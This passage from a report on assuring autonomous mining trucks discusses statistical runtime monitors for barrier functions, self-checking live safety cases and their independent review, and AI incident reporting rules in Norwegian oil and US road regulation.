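Cao and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting states. For two systems with valid barrier functions and α at 5 per cent, the adaptive rule's alarm rate did not exceed 0.9 per cent from any starting state. For two systems where the function was wrong, its alarm rate exceeded 5 per cent from 82 and 79 per cent of the starting states, compared with only 18 and 24 per cent for a rule that always made the largest bet.

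However, detection was slow. One of the functions was wrong from the first step, but the evidence took about 300 of the 400 steps to reach the threshold. In that system, 42.9 per cent of runs became unsafe without intervention. Stopping at the alarm, with a setting that required stronger evidence early in a run, reduced this to 22.7 per cent, so more than half of the runs that would have become unsafe still did.

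The monitor was also tested on a simulated robot arm running a learned policy, with faults such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a permitted workspace. Without the monitor, this happened in 83 of 180 faulty runs. When the arm stopped at the monitor's alarm, it happened in 19. That result used a threshold that was lower early in the run, and the formula allows this threshold to raise false alarms in up to about 27 per cent of normal runs. None occurred in 30 normal runs, but 30 runs can't rule out a rate of 9 per cent. With the threshold that kept the limit at 10 per cent, the arm left the workspace in 40 faulty runs.

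When the more sensitive alarm came before the exit, it typically gave 2.6 seconds of warning. In many of the failures, the arm left in less than two seconds, before enough evidence had built up. A truck moving at 12 m/s covers 24 m in two seconds.

The monitor tests the condition and does not predict accidents. In one of the simulated systems, it raised an alarm in 47 per cent of runs, and none became unsafe. Those alarms were still correct, because a disturbance added to the simulation had made the barrier function invalid. This is the method's most attractive property for the mine, since an alarm could show that the argument about tipping has failed before any truck tips over. However, a lack of alarms does not show that the function is valid.

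The limit on false alarms also applies to each run separately. If a run is one shift and α is 0.05, a truck working 700 shifts a year could have up to 35 false alarms on average. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5 per cent, the mine could divide α by 700, which raises the threshold from 20 to 14,000. Because the evidence multiplies, it would take only about three times as long to reach the higher threshold under a steady trend.

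After the alarms, Cao and colleagues used the recorded runs to correct the policy's commands. The arm then left the workspace in 1 of the 180 runs and completed its task in 101, up from 12 before the correction. At the mine, the corrected controller would be a new version and would go through its own shadow run and staged release.

#### When the alarm comes too late

Monitoring may reveal a fault only after someone is hurt. In Digi.no's *Vi må bygge systemer som tåler at KI feiler* (2026), Christian Agrell, who directs AI research at DNV, describes how an autonomous ship might misread its surroundings and choose a course that makes a collision more likely. The rest of the system then has to notice and intervene before the consequences are serious.

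The robot-arm results support this objection for fast failures, and a monthly count of demands is even slower. The mine therefore can't use monitoring to justify a weak braking function, but it can use monitoring to detect changes that take days or months, such as worn brakes, a dusty season or pickup drivers who have started pulling out in front of trucks. It should also prefer indicators that change early, such as conflicting sensor readings, which can occur a thousand times before the first near miss. A collision count gives no warning before the first collision.

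### Safety cases that check themselves

Even a good alarm achieves little if nobody keeps the safety case up to date. *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) connects each claim in a safety case to the files that support it, such as a spreadsheet of failure rates, a diagram of the control logic or a mathematical proof. Most links include a short program that checks whether the file still supports the claim, and separate software rechecks the proofs. If an engineer deletes a necessary step from the control logic, the software marks the affected part of the safety case as unsupported.

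Wei and colleagues' main example is an underwater vehicle that works in an enclosed pond. One claim in its safety case is that the vehicle slows to 0.1 m/s when it senses a fixed obstacle nearby, which depends on the sensors working. While the vehicle operates, the software checks six sensor readings every 50 milliseconds. For example, the depth of an obstacle must be between −10 and 0, and its relative distance in each horizontal direction must be between −50 and 50. If a reading is outside its range, the software marks that part of the safety case as invalid. The software never steers the vehicle, but the vehicle can use the result to go to a safe state. Wei and colleagues ran this check on simulated data because the vehicle was not yet ready for operational trials.

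A range check finds a sensor that reports an impossible number, but not one that reports an obstacle's distance as 30 when it is 20. The mine would get more from claims that software can compare with a direct measurement: the truck braked at 3 m/s² or more this morning, its last full brake test was less than six months ago, and its software hash matches the approved one. If any of these claims is false, the computer could prevent the truck from starting.

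The method may also save work. Three engineers each built a safety case for the same power supply. The one who worked by hand took 505 minutes, while the one with the full software took 87 and also included the live checks, which the handmade case lacked. Only one person used each method, so some of the difference may be due to the people. However, evaluation may be too slow for frequent checks of a large safety case. Evaluating 109 elements took 0.1 seconds and evaluating 5,689 took 4.1 seconds, so a check every 50 milliseconds can probably cover only a small part of such a case.

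#### Who reviews a case that keeps changing?

An independent reviewer approves a particular safety case. If software updates it 20 times a second, nobody can review the resulting 72,000 evaluations an hour. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the safety case needs independent evaluation, but leave this out of their process diagram because they see it as part of every activity.

People who can change the rules pose a greater danger than changing readings. Suppose the live case keeps failing because braking on one truck measures 2.9 m/s². A busy engineer could lower the limit to 2.8 m/s², and the case would be valid again within a fraction of a second. The filter would still assume 3 m/s², so the truck would be less safe than before the check existed.

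The mine can let software update the readings in its live safety case and withdraw support from a claim, but allow only an engineer with the independent verifier's agreement to change a claim, a limit or a checking program. The verifier reviews each of the engineer's changes and a sample of the software's work, including some cases where the software found nothing wrong. British offshore law has a similar division, in which the verifier comments on material changes. Under these rules, a live safety case could get more scrutiny than a paper one, because it records each time a claim failed and what the mine did about it.

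### Learning from other people's incidents

One mine's 30 trucks will produce few serious events, so much of the evidence has to come from other companies. In Norway's oil industry, that evidence didn't exist in 2025. Havtil had no reports of AI incidents and no criteria for them, had seen no systematic reporting within the companies, and stated that no one had investigated an incident involving AI. The absence of reports is therefore hardly evidence of safety, since an incident may have been recorded as a sensor fault or an operator's mistake.

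Havtil has become more active since then, mostly in checking how companies qualify new technology. Besides issuing orders to Equinor and Vår Energi, it audited Aker BP's Yggdrasil development and found breaches, including in the qualification of automated sequences and an emergency disconnect function. It is now extending its audits of AI to more companies, according to PetroTimes' *Na Uy thanh tra việc ứng dụng AI trong ngành dầu khí*. Some companies keep a register of their AI systems, but many lack a full overview, particularly of AI inside suppliers' products. A company that doesn't know a product contains AI can't report that the AI failed. None of these measures sets criteria for reporting AI incidents, and there is no sign of such criteria elsewhere in the Norwegian regime.

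Reporting rules need not be difficult to write. In 2021, the American road-safety regulator ordered companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system had been in use within the 30 seconds before the crash, so companies did not have to decide first whether the automation was to blame. Mines could adopt the same test and also report events without a collision, such as a braking function stopping a truck less than 10 m from a person. Each report would need to include the software version and the hours driven with it, so that another mine considering that version could calculate the rate of reported events.
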